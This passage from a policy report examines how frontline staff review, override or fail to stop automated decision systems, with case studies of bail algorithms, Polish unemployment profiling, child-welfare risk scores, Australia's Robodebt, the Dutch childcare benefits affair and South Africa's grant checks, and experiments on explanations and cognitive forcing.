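The researchers got around the selective labels problem by using the court's rota, which assigned cases to judges almost at random. A judge who releases 80% of defendants should be compared with the algorithm releasing the 80% it rates safest, because a judge who releases fewer people will see less misconduct without being any better at predicting it. The judge will have jailed some of the people in the algorithm's 80%, so their behaviour if released is unknown. But other judges released nearly everyone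 with similar scores. The researchers followed the trend from stricter to more lenient judges to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if everyone in that group had gone free.

An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen overrides at random. On average, the judges' overrides raised the share of released defendants who missed court or faced a new arrest by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

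The better judges overrode the algorithm at rates similar to their colleagues', for similar scores and for defendants who looked alike on the facts available to the algorithm, so a court manager who had only the override log could not have told the two groups apart.

The difference seems to come from how judges used facts that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. Court data showed that the weaker judges also gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address. They became more likely to detain low-risk people just after a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. The weaker judges were also more likely to have worked in law enforcement, though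 both groups had similar years of experience.

Each report listed all the facts behind the score, and the court had trained these judges in the points system, so they could have recalculated the score. Even so, most of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. They may have had too little other information. They usually decided from the report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, with the defendant on a video link. The Wisconsin judge, who apparently did better than the algorithm there, could learn more in court.

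The results depend on the assumptions that the trend across judges gives a good estimate for people whom nobody released, and that judges were trying only to prevent missed court dates and new crimes, as the law required. A judge who cared most about violent crime might look unskilled on a broader measure of misconduct, but the researchers got similar results under several definitions, including violent crime alone.

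Outside pressure can change the override rate without improving decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behaviour shortly afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed.

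The estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise to identify the best ones, even with an average of about 600 cases each, which makes it hard to let only the best judges override the algorithm. A benefits office with fewer cases per reviewer and no random assignment would find it even harder to identify its best reviewers.

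## Interviews and observation of frontline staff

Override records seldom show why staff accept an output, so researchers have interviewed and surveyed staff and recorded their meetings. Some of the most detailed work comes from Poland, where employment counsellors were critical of their software but almost never overrode it.

### Profiling unemployed people in Poland

From 2014 to 2019, employment offices in Poland had to place each unemployed person in one of three "profiles of assistance". The software used 24 questions. It took the answers to eight, including age, sex, education and time out of work, from the office's records. A counsellor asked the other 16 in an interview and ticked the closest answers on a list. The labour ministry advised counsellors to hide the list so that people could not tailor their replies.

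Each answer scored from 0 to 8 points, and a higher total meant lower "employability". In *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska show that people who said they had registered mainly for help in finding work scored 0 for that answer. Those who wanted health insurance scored 4, and those who wanted a pre-retirement benefit scored 8. Being a woman added one point.

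| Profile | Total points | Help available |
|---|---|---|
| First | Up to 22 | Mainly job placement, with training or a business subsidy in "justified" cases |
| Second | More than 22, up to 59 | The widest range, including counselling, training, apprenticeships and subsidised jobs |
| Third | More than 59, up to 155 | No regular programmes, only optional or outsourced schemes that were rarely available |

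About a third of unemployed people ended up in the third profile and so lost access to most help. They kept free health insurance and no longer had to look for work to qualify for it, which probably suited some of them.

Unemployed people could not appeal against their profiles, and some did not know they had one, so the counsellor's power to change a profile was the main protection against a wrong result. A 2014 Polish government regulation also let an office set a new profile when someone's situation changed, but this did not help people whom the software had misjudged from the start.

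### How often counsellors changed a profile

According to the ministry, counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?"), report that this low figure comes from the first six months of profiling. About half of the counsellors had not changed a single profile, and in nearly a third of offices nobody had. Changes probably became more common later, but they stayed below 4%.

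In 2019 the same researchers surveyed one randomly chosen counsellor in each of 190 offices and asked what they did when a profile seemed wrong. A third said they never changed it or usually did not, 9% said they changed it about half the time, and 58% said they usually or always did. These answers are consistent with so few changes only if profiles rarely seemed wrong or counsellors dealt with doubtful cases in some other way. Counsellors may also have overstated how often they changed profiles.

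The ministry treated the low override rate as evidence that the tool worked. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues show that the ministry never properly tested whether the questionnaire measured employability. In an internal report, it reasoned that the tool was doing its job because employment office staff had not objected to it in large numbers. But the ministry had noted in other documents that counsellors avoided making changes, so it had good reason to doubt that their silence meant approval. It later added a list of ready-made justifications to encourage counsellors to correct profiles they thought wrong.

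### Why counsellors accepted profiles they doubted

Research on why people over-rely on automation has mostly examined the limits of human attention and judgement. In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues that the setting matters too, and identifies four kinds of influence on frontline oversight: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The Polish evidence includes examples of each.

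The ministry's policy was ambiguous. It left the final decision to counsellors, but it had introduced the tool partly because it considered their unaided judgement too subjective. Its handbook said counsellors could change a profile if they sensed a mismatch between a person's attitude and answers, so it presented the override mainly as a safeguard against dishonest claimants rather than faulty software.

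Counsellors also had no standard for judging a profile, because the law did not say who belonged in which one. The ministry had chosen the cutoffs to meet target group sizes, at first 60% of people in the second profile and 20% in each of the others. A counsellor might feel strongly that someone belonged in the second profile, but could not point to a rule that the assigned profile violated.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report that in 2014 each counsellor was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people. That December the average profiling interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. A two-minute written justification would have lengthened those interviews by at least half.

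*When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) describes managers as intermediaries between national policy and frontline staff. Offices with better employment results got extra money that they could pay out as bonuses, so managers had a financial reason to care who received help. One senior manager told staff to offer training to motivated people from the first profile because "you have to pick raisins and invest in them". This manager was happy for staff to use discretion when it improved the office's figures. Moving someone who was hard to place from the third profile to the second would probably have made those figures worse, so a manager could discourage such a change without forbidding it.

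Counsellors' view of their job also mattered. Some believed that most people in the third profile had registered only to get health insurance and did not want work. One called the profile "a big plus" because it left more time for people the counsellor could help. A counsellor who thinks this way has little reason to look for people the software has wrongly placed in that profile.

The software discouraged counsellors from changing a profile. They had to justify any change, and the software displayed a green warning that all changes were recorded. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska attribute counsellors' reluctance partly to the time a change took and partly to the possibility that the ministry would check up on them.

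These influences operated together, so the interviews cannot show how much each one contributed. But the law and the software were the same everywhere, so they don't explain why some offices made no changes at all. At the national rate, an office that profiled 1,000 people would change about six profiles on average, and would change none by chance only about one time in 300. Unless the offices without changes were very small, local conditions such as management probably mattered too.

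### Changing the answers instead

Counsellors could also influence a profile before the software calculated it. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that staff who were reluctant to override the tool sometimes quietly worked around it.

The questionnaire left counsellors plenty of room for judgement, because its questions sounded open-ended but each reply had to fit a fixed list. In the 2019 survey, 61% of counsellors said that in at least half of their interviews they heard replies that were not on the list, and 82% said they rephrased questions at least that often. The list of obstacles to finding work, for example, did not include homelessness or a criminal record, and had no "other" option.

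Counsellors handled homelessness in several ways. One ticked "too much competition" if a person's only problem was having no address, and "lack of job-search skills and self-presentation" if the problem was hygiene. Others asked about health or motivation until they found an obstacle that was on the list. Some made sure homeless people ended up in the third profile whatever their score.

A counsellor's choice of one answer could decide the result, and the log would not record that choice as an override. Suppose a man's other 23 answers add up to 57 points, and he says he registered because he needs health insurance and would like a job. If the counsellor ticks "health insurance" as his main reason, he gets 61 points and goes into the third profile. If the counsellor ticks help with finding work, he stays at 57 and can apply for training.

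The figure of 0.58% therefore understates how much counsellors influenced the results. It is unclear how often they did so on purpose, because a deliberate attempt to help someone and a hurried guess would look the same in the data. One experienced counsellor said "we need to steer" the conversation, but meant explaining a confusing question, not aiming for a particular profile.

Workarounds of this kind can help one person while making the system harder to fix. If counsellors record homelessness as "too much competition", the ministry's data will not show that the questionnaire lacks an important answer. Workarounds also protect the unemployed person less than an open override would, because they cannot see which answer the counsellor ticked or read a reason for it.

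### Unequal effort at the Home Office

The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool, which recommends cases for immigration enforcement, has a similar imbalance. Officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. The campaign group Privacy International complained about the tool to the Information Commissioner's Office in August 2025. The Home Office responds that staff make the decisions and have no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations.

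That answer does not address the difference in effort between accepting and rejecting a recommendation. Suppose an official reviews 40 cases a day, doubts eight of the recommendations and needs five minutes to explain each rejection. Rejecting all eight would take 40 minutes, and accepting them would take almost no time. An official with a long queue therefore has a reason to accept recommendations they doubt, even if no manager has set a target.

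Written explanations can help the agency spot a recurring fault. But when acceptance needs no explanation, the agency cannot tell whether an official considered the case or just clicked. The Polish interviews make it reasonable to worry that Home Office staff accept bad recommendations, since having to write a justification was one of the things that discouraged counsellors from overriding the system. The rule does not prove that Home Office staff do this.

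### Child protection meetings in Colorado

Staff in Douglas County, Colorado, were much less inclined to follow their software. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in which teams decided whether to investigate 207 reports of abuse or neglect. The meetings were part of the trial by Fitzpatrick and colleagues that COVID disrupted. Randomly chosen teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would be removed from home within two years.

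These teams discussed the family's history and the new report and reached a provisional decision before opening the score, which they were then supposed to take into account. Teams spent about 12 minutes on a report on average, though some took one minute and others 40.

When the score matched their decision, the caseworkers said so and moved on, and the researchers found no case in which anyone questioned a matching score. Mid-range scores frustrated the caseworkers because they had to choose between investigating and doing nothing. One called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". The screen also showed the percentage of children removed from home at each score, which was below 5% for scores under 9 and 35% for a score of 20, but the teams discussed only the score.

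The staff usually looked for a reason to discount the score when it contradicted their decision. They said, for example, that the tool gave too much weight to old events or could not take into account that a social worker was already helping the family. One team declined to investigate a child with a score of 19 because the concerns were "from the past" and the agency had already looked into them.

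Some of these reasons were sound. The tool did not use the new report, so it could not account for a fresh injury. Other reasons were based on mistakes about how the tool worked. Staff can therefore reach their own judgement and still dismiss a score for a false reason. Caseworkers could see parents' criminal records and assumed that the tool used them, but it had no access to them. One guessed that a score was low because the only record was a drink-driving charge.

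Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a score. In one, a team had decided not to investigate a report of physical abuse, then saw a score of 16 and reconsidered some unexplained cuts. In the other, a score of 20 led a team to alert colleagues who were already reviewing an earlier report about the same child. Only some of the 207 reports had scores, so the share of scored reports whose decisions changed was higher than two in 207, but still small.

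The researchers also found no significant association between scores and decisions, and took this as confirmation that scores rarely changed minds. But the estimate is too imprecise to settle the matter, because it is compatible with a ten-point rise in the score cutting the odds of an investigation by more than half or raising them by nearly 80%. A lack of association would also be odd if the score and the caseworkers were both good at recognising danger, because high scores and investigations should then coincide even if nobody looked at the score. A possible explanation is that the score estimated the likelihood of removal over two years, while the team considered whether the report needed a visit.

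The transcripts are good evidence that staff do not automatically defer to a score. They give less reason to think staff would notice a broken tool. If the software had developed a fault like the one in Allegheny County, these teams would probably have made much the same decisions, which would have protected many families. But they had an explanation ready for almost any surprising score, so they might never have reported the fault. One caseworker did propose a clear test, saying there would be "a problem" with the tool if a child's death in the family did not produce a high score.

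Working conditions probably explain much of the difference from Poland. The Colorado teams formed an opinion before they saw the score, discussed it with colleagues and had no default to overturn. A Polish counsellor spent a few minutes with each person, received a finished profile and had to justify any change. The Colorado teams also knew that researchers were recording them, and the tool was new, so their habits may have changed since.

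Child welfare caseworkers can rely on software much more heavily when they have to use it. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) reports on a two-year study of an agency where the law required staff to use algorithms for decisions such as choosing foster carers and setting their pay. Staff relied on the tools even though they found them impractical and frustrating.

### Nurses who need permission

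Nurses can often check a recommendation by examining the patient, which gives them better evidence than a Polish counsellor had. Some still cannot reject the software's advice on their own. In a 2023 survey of 1,042 registered nurses by the union National Nurses United, 24% said that an algorithm had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interests. Of these nurses, 17% said they were allowed to override the algorithm, 31% said they were not, and 34% said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor.

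The survey is weak evidence of how common these rules are. Nurses who had clashed with software may have been more likely to respond, and the union was campaigning for limits on such tools. The override figures come from only about 250 people, so the 31% who could not override are fewer than 80 nurses. The results do not show whether the nurses or the algorithms were right. They do show that some nurses have, or believe they have, less authority than their training would suggest.

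Requiring permission for an override can make it risky for staff as well as slow. In 2023, a cancer nurse in California told the *Wall Street Journal* about an alert for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that seemed plainly wrong for a patient with leukaemia. The nurse could override it with a doctor's approval but feared discipline if the alert turned out to be right, so took the blood sample that hospital rules required.

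### Blame and the moral crumple zone

The nurse's fear resembles what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person closest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, even if they had little control over it, and this protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's examples is the crash of Air France Flight 447, where much of the criticism fell on the pilots.

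Elish's idea describes who gets blamed after a failure, but it does not by itself predict what staff will do beforehand. A worried reviewer could accept an output to share responsibility with the software, or override it to avoid a disaster. The safer choice for the reviewer depends largely on which mistake other people are likely to notice.

In Poland, accepting the automated profile was much safer for counsellors than changing it. A person wrongly placed in the third profile could not appeal and might not know about the mistake, while any change left a record of the counsellor's reasons. The Home Office rule creates a similar difference because only rejecting a recommendation requires an explanation, which somebody could later criticise.

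In child protection, the mistake people notice is leaving a child in danger. Fear of blame should therefore make staff more willing to investigate, whatever the software recommends. They would then accept a high score and override a low one. The transcripts fit this prediction, since both changed decisions moved towards taking action after a high score. The Allegheny County records also fit it, where staff made up for scores that were too low but did little about scores that were too high.

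Cheng and Chouldechova's explanation, that staff care more about missing a child in danger, could explain the same pattern even if staff did not fear blame. The transcripts contain one direct sign of pressure from above. A team that had decided not to investigate worried that a supervisor would reverse the decision "because of the score". But Eiermann and colleagues found that such scores did not usually change a team's mind, so this worry did not always make staff give way.

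A proper test would vary the threat of blame while keeping the cases the same. Mosier and colleagues' simulator experiment on accountability came closest, but the pilots did not risk their jobs and their mistakes could not hurt anyone. A benefits agency could learn more by removing names from the override log in some of its offices and comparing how often staff reject an output there and in its other offices.

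## Who stops a faulty system

An override or a quiet workaround protects one person from a faulty system, but the fault keeps affecting everyone else until somebody stops the system. Some car makers and oil companies let ordinary workers stop a whole process. Government agencies rarely do, and several faulty systems ran for years after people inside the agency had pointed out what was wrong.

### The cord on the assembly line

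The EDPS's phrase "stop-the-line" comes from manufacturing. On a Toyota assembly line, every worker can reach the cord or button of a signalling system called *andon*. A worker who finds a loose part, or can't finish a task in time, pulls the cord. A board lights up to show where the trouble is, and a team leader comes over while the line keeps moving. If they solve the problem before the car reaches the end of the workstation, the team leader cancels the signal. Otherwise that section of the line stops.

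In a 1992 Harvard Business School case study of Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, Kazuhiro Mishina reported that a worker pulled the cord nearly a dozen times a shift on average, and that typically one of those pulls stopped the line. Most pulls are therefore requests for help. A worker needs little evidence to make one, because a false alarm takes only a minute or so of a colleague's time.

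Toyota's production line stops if nobody solves a reported problem, whereas software keeps issuing decisions when a manager ignores a caseworker's email. An agency could copy Toyota by automatically halting a type of decision if managers have not dealt with a set number of similar reports by a deadline. It would have to count reports across the whole office, because a single reviewer sees too few errors to tell a system fault from chance errors.

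### Stop-work authority in oil and gas

Since 2013, US rules have required offshore oil and gas operators to let anyone on a facility stop work that poses an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm, without fear of reprisal. Anyone told to stop must do so immediately, and the person in charge must make sure the work stops in an orderly way. Work can resume only when the person with ultimate authority on the facility decides that the danger has passed, and the operator must document that decision.

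A test of imminent danger is much harder to meet than the threshold for pulling a cord. A caseworker who noticed a small but steady number of wrong debts probably could not have met it, even if the debts eventually harmed thousands of people.

People may also have the authority to stop a system and not use it. In July 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Claymore, a neighbouring platform connected to the same pipeline, went on producing oil for about an hour after the fire began, although a colleague urged its manager to shut down. Stopping production is expensive, and the person who stops it has to justify the cost before anyone knows whether the shutdown was necessary.

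Ordinary workers feel this pressure too. Weber, MacGregor and colleagues took the title of their 2018 study of stop-work decisions from a worker's remark, "We can stop work, but then nothing gets done." Even a count of stoppages would be hard to interpret, as override rates are, because a platform where nobody stops work may be very safe, or its staff may be afraid to speak.

### How Robodebt worked

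Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Taskforce establishment and inquiry outcomes*. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The Department of Human Services had long compared the income people reported with their tax records, but a mismatch only prompted a compliance officer to investigate. Officers investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year.

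Robodebt replaced much of that inquiry with an automated calculation, as the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains. The software divided a person's annual earnings, taken from tax office records, by 26 to get a fortnightly average, then compared that average with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to prove that they had not under-reported. Anyone who couldn't received a demand for repayment.

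Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She correctly reports that she earned nothing while on benefits. The software averages her annual income of A$26,000 to A$1,000 a fortnight, so it counts A$1,000 as unreported income in every fortnight she was on benefits. She may need payslips from several years ago to clear herself.

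Robodebt's output was much easier to understand than the Swedish tool's category. It helps separate the problem of recognizing an error from the problem of lacking the power to stop it, which usually occur together. Many staff could see, without understanding neural networks, that people with irregular work would get false debts, but they couldn't prevent it.

### What staff reported

The first warnings came before the launch. In 2014 the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, obtained legal advice that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In January 2015 an official there drafted an email that said the proposal was "not supported by current policy or legislation", but a later edit softened the wording, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. The proposal that ministers approved that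 March did not mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing it.

Frontline staff noticed the problem once they saw the debts. In early 2016 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, wrote to her supervisor and an internal help desk because she worried that averaging would create debts people did not owe. She retired in mid-2017 after her warnings went unheeded, The Canberra Times reported. Another former employee, Baker, later testified that staff had no training in how to review an averaged debt. When they raised concerns, managers replied that the system was "working as intended", according to The Qldr's *‘Bizarre’ debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees*. This was true in the narrow sense that the software did what its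 designers wanted.

It is less clear whether staff could at least have corrected individual debts. The EDPS says that in theory they had the power and understanding to override the software, but that targets rewarded the number of debt notices over their accuracy. But a parliamentary inquiry heard of a case in which employees could not override the automated process. Both accounts may be right, because the scheme went through four versions and staff had different roles in each.

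Melissa Donnelly, national secretary of the public sector union, wrote that managers had used the public service's code of conduct to silence staff who raised concerns. A union has an interest in that view, but other evidence supports it. The New Daily (2024) reported that a public service inquiry found senior leaders were intimidating and had created a culture in which employees felt unable to raise risks. According to Johnson (2023), some staff who made submissions to the Royal Commission, the public inquiry into the scheme, still refused to be named for fear of repercussions.

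### A pause that changed too little

By the end of 2016 the scheme had drawn heavy public criticism, and in January 2017 the department paused its online system to make improvements. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined the scheme and concluded in April that it complied with the law. The department then resumed the online system, which still used averaging.

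The Ombudsman did not have the full facts. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation, although she had raised concerns about averaging in early 2015. According to InDaily's *Robodebt officials ‘co-wrote’ Ombudsman’s report* (2022), a Human Services official also admitted trying to influence the Ombudsman's report, which a minister then used to defend the scheme. The department had paused the system but restarted it without removing the main fault. A reviewer's right to trigger a pause would have the same weakness if the managers who defended the system could also decide when to restart it.

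Individual appeals did not stop the scheme either. A tribunal could cancel one person's debt, which amounted to an override, but the ruling did not oblige the department to change its method for anyone else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing significant first-instance rulings and alerting senior officials to those with wider legal implications.

The scheme ended because people took the government to court. While legal aid lawyers were pursuing test cases in 2019, the government asked its Solicitor-General for an opinion. The Solicitor-General advised in September that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law. In November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income. On 27 November, the Federal Court made orders in a case brought by Deanna Amato. The orders, to which the government consented,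 treated such a debt decision as legally irrational because averages alone did not prove that anyone owed money.

By then, Robodebt had raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, according to *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026). The government had to repay or write off A$1.751 billion, and Carney puts the total at A$2.4 billion after a further settlement in 2025. The Royal Commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives after receiving debts.

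The 57 recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme include consulting frontline staff when designing programmes, giving them better ways to send feedback, and having senior managers spend time in frontline work. None would let frontline staff pause a system. Better feedback might not have been enough, because managers had received the warnings and rejected them. Carney argues that the reforms since Robodebt have restored ways to correct individual errors but do little about the deeper causes of systemic harm.

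### The Netherlands and Poland

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority demanded that parents repay a whole year's benefit over small errors or missing documents. Its software helped select which claims to check. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser there, wrote in an internal memo that the authority had treated a group of parents unlawfully and should compensate them. Managers did not follow this advice, and the memo became public only in 2020.

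Parents, lawyers, journalists and members of parliament exposed the affair. In October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, abandoned an interpretation of the law that it had upheld for years, under which parents who could not prove part of their costs lost the entire benefit. Stopping the software would not have been enough, because staff who reviewed selected claims by hand had to apply the same harsh rule.

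In Poland, national law required local government employment offices to profile unemployed people, so a local manager could not switch the profiling tool off. The national human rights commissioner challenged the scheme, and in June 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that a statute, not a ministerial regulation, had to specify which personal data the offices could use. The government withdrew the tool in 2019. The Tribunal did not rule on whether the profiles were accurate, so the rarely used override played no part in the outcome.

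### South Africa's grant checks

South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020, during the pandemic. About 8 million people now receive R370 (about US$23) a month. Software checks applicants' bank accounts and compares their details with government databases. Under regulations issued in April 2022, the bank check prevailed if it conflicted with the databases. Any deposit could count as income, including a loan or money received for someone else (Wits University, *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant*, 2026).

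Appeals offered little protection, because applicants could not submit new evidence. Someone refused a grant over a loan from a cousin, for example, could not prove on appeal that the money was a loan. The government conceded in court that the procedure was too narrow, according to the judgment in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025). *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the two organisations that had brought the case, a think tank and a campaign group, were telling the appeal court that 99% of appeals failed and 33% of database checks were wrong. These are one side's figures, but if the error rate for database checks is even roughly right, the failure rate for appeals can't mean that the original decisions were sound.

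The think tank and the campaign group had earlier relied on a 2021 research report. Officials told its researchers that the unemployment data were more than a year or two out of date, and the researchers inferred that the system wrongly rejected about 35% of eligible people, or 4.5 million out of 13 million. The officials therefore knew about the stale data more than three years before the court ruled. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, but the new regulations also lowered the income limit, so the software did not necessarily cause the whole fall.

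In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the bank and database checks. Two months later it allowed the government to appeal because of the case's "complexity and seriousness" (Damons, 2025, *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*). The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The Treasury warned that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year, and the judges questioned whether an online system unfairly excluded people without phones or internet access (Damons, 2026, *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*).

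Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the court had not given judgment by 25 November. An appeal normally suspends a South African court's order, so the High Court's ruling has not yet ended the checks.

| System | Early internal warning | Who had the power to stop it | Who stopped it | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | Legal advice in 2014 | Ministers and department heads | The government in November 2019, during court cases | About five years |
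| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | Legal adviser's memo in March 2017 | Tax authority managers, ministers and parliament | The Council of State ended the all-or-nothing rule in October 2019, under public pressure | Two years and seven months |
| Profiling tool, Poland | No clear warning from counsellors on record | Labour ministry and parliament | The government in 2019, after a Constitutional Tribunal ruling | About five years from launch |
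| Grant checks, South Africa | Officials told researchers about outdated data by October 2021 | Social development minister | Nobody yet; the High Court ruled against the checks in January 2025 | More than three years to the ruling, with an appeal pending |

### Whether frontline staff ever caused the stop

Frontline staff did not directly stop any of these four systems. Some Robodebt staff spoke anonymously to journalists before the 2017 pause. This may have helped indirectly, but their influence is hard to separate from that of the people who received false debts. Palmen's memo did more to show what the Dutch tax authority had known than to change what it did at the time.

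The courts and governments acted mainly on legal grounds, probably in part because a claimant's lawyer can show that a rule is unlawful without seeing the agency's error rates. A system that is lawful but often wrong may be harder for outsiders to stop, in which case its reviewers' reports would matter more.

Two cases are partial counter-examples. HMRC paused its travel-data enquiries within months of starting them, but it made that decision as an organisation, and the NAO doesn't attribute it to a reviewer. The closest example of frontline staff halting automation is a plant described by Bainbridge, where operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were there. The operators had a switch within reach and knew how to run the process without the computer.

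Like accident reports, these histories leave out most of the cases in which staff stopped a fault early. Suppose 100 government systems develop a fault, and staff get 90 of them stopped within a week by phoning the technical team. The other ten run for years and end in court. Someone who read only the inquiry reports would conclude that staff never stop a faulty system, even though they stopped 90 of the 100. The true share could be far lower, but nobody can estimate it unless agencies record brief stoppages, as Toyota can count pulls of the cord.

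### Finding a safe state

Stopping an assembly line does little harm, but a claimant whose benefit payment stops may be unable to buy food. The meaning of the AI Act's "safe state" for benefits would depend on which decisions the system makes.

The simplest fallback is to freeze only adverse decisions. Robodebt issued debts and did not pay benefits, so the government could have halted it at any time without interrupting anyone's income. The main drawback would have been a delay in recovering genuine overpayments. Fear of leaving claimants unpaid can't explain why the scheme ran for four years. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended a limited freeze of this kind, under which the agency would not pursue a debt while someone was disputing it, unless the law expressly allowed it to. That would protect people who dispute a debt, but not those who pay a false one because they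 assume the government is right.

A freeze works less well for new applications. If South Africa stopped issuing refusals but did not approve anyone either, applicants would have no decision and no money. The agency could instead pay by default, approving people provisionally until it can check them. In March 2023, 14 million people applied for the grant and 8.3 million were successful. Paying the other 5.7 million the grant, then R350, would have cost about R2 billion a month, or about R24 billion a year, on top of a budget of R36 billion. The Treasury told the High Court that without bank checks the grant would in effect become universal.

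Paying by default can also leave people with debts they can't repay, if the agency demands the money back after they have spent it. An agency should decide whether provisional payments are recoverable and tell claimants before they accept the money.

Manual processing avoids both problems if there are enough trained staff. Poland could have managed this fairly easily, because counsellors already interviewed each unemployed person and had worked without profiles before 2014. Robodebt was far too large for manual processing, because compliance officers working at the earlier rate of 20,000 files a year would have needed about 40 years to review its 794,000 debts. Spending even ten minutes on each of South Africa's 14 million applications would take 2.3 million hours, or a month's work for more than 15,000 people.

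Agencies can combine these fallbacks. For example, South Africa could keep paying people it had approved the month before, pay new applicants provisionally, and use its limited staff to check the applications most likely to be fraudulent. Some money would go to people who no longer qualified, but nobody who depended on the grant would lose it because of the pause. The agency would have to set this up before launch, because caseworkers can't design a new payment process on the day they discover a fault.

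## Tests of measures meant to improve review

Few wrong outputs lead to a pause, so agencies also need reviewers who can catch them one at a time. Researchers have tested several ways to help reviewers do this, mostly in experiments with simulated software. A measure that makes reviewers catch more errors may also make them reject more correct outputs, so a useful test has to count both.

### Explaining the output

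A reviewer who can see the reasons behind an output should in principle be able to notice a bad output. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* with 220 US clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, who chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. Each clinician saw five cases without advice and 12 with a recommendation that supposedly came from a machine-learning model. The researchers chose the recommendations themselves and made a third of them wrong. Clinicians scored 1 for a drug that a panel of specialists considered the best choice, 0.5 for a fair one and 0 for a poor one.

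| Advice | Explanation shown | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.357 |
| Wrong | None | 0.298 |
| Wrong | A note that the advice was based on diagnosis codes | 0.311 |
| Wrong | Four features of the patient's history behind the prediction | 0.262 |
| Wrong | Prescribing rules that applied to the patient | 0.327 |

Only one of the four versions of wrong advice, the one with the list of features, led to significantly lower scores than no advice. The gap between 0.262 and 0.298 could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that the list made wrong advice more harmful. There is also no sign that the list helped clinicians reject wrong advice. Clinicians gained little from correct advice, averaging 0.384 with it, while the simulated system would have scored 0.667 alone.

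Explanations seem to work better when they make an answer quick to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) found such a benefit. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots that summarises this research, explanations reduced over-reliance across five studies with 731 participants only when checking took less effort than doing the task unaided.

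*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested explanations on tasks where people could check a suggestion quickly. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network with a number on each link, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, and full explanations reduced it more. Anyone can check a path by adding up the numbers on its links, but a psychiatrist can't check a prediction about a drug that way.

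Agencies should therefore distinguish between explaining an output and giving reviewers facts to check it against. A caseworker can do little with "Income: strong effect", which describes how the software reached its answer, but can compare "Income in March: £1,450, from the tax register, last updated in January" with a payslip. That comparison could expose an outdated income record that would otherwise mislead every reviewer in the office. The records that helped Allegheny County's hotline staff make up for low scores contained such facts.

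Showing facts also has drawbacks. The agency has to trace each input to its source and keep the dates accurate, and the caseworker needs time to compare them. When the software makes a prediction, the caseworker can use the facts to spot a wrong input, but not to tell whether the software has given a correct input too much weight.

### Judging before seeing the output

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that interrupts a quick decision and makes the person think. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three. One required participants to make their own choice before they saw an AI's suggestion, and then let them change it. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and the third made them click a button to see it. The study compared these designs with two that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and with a condition that had no AI.

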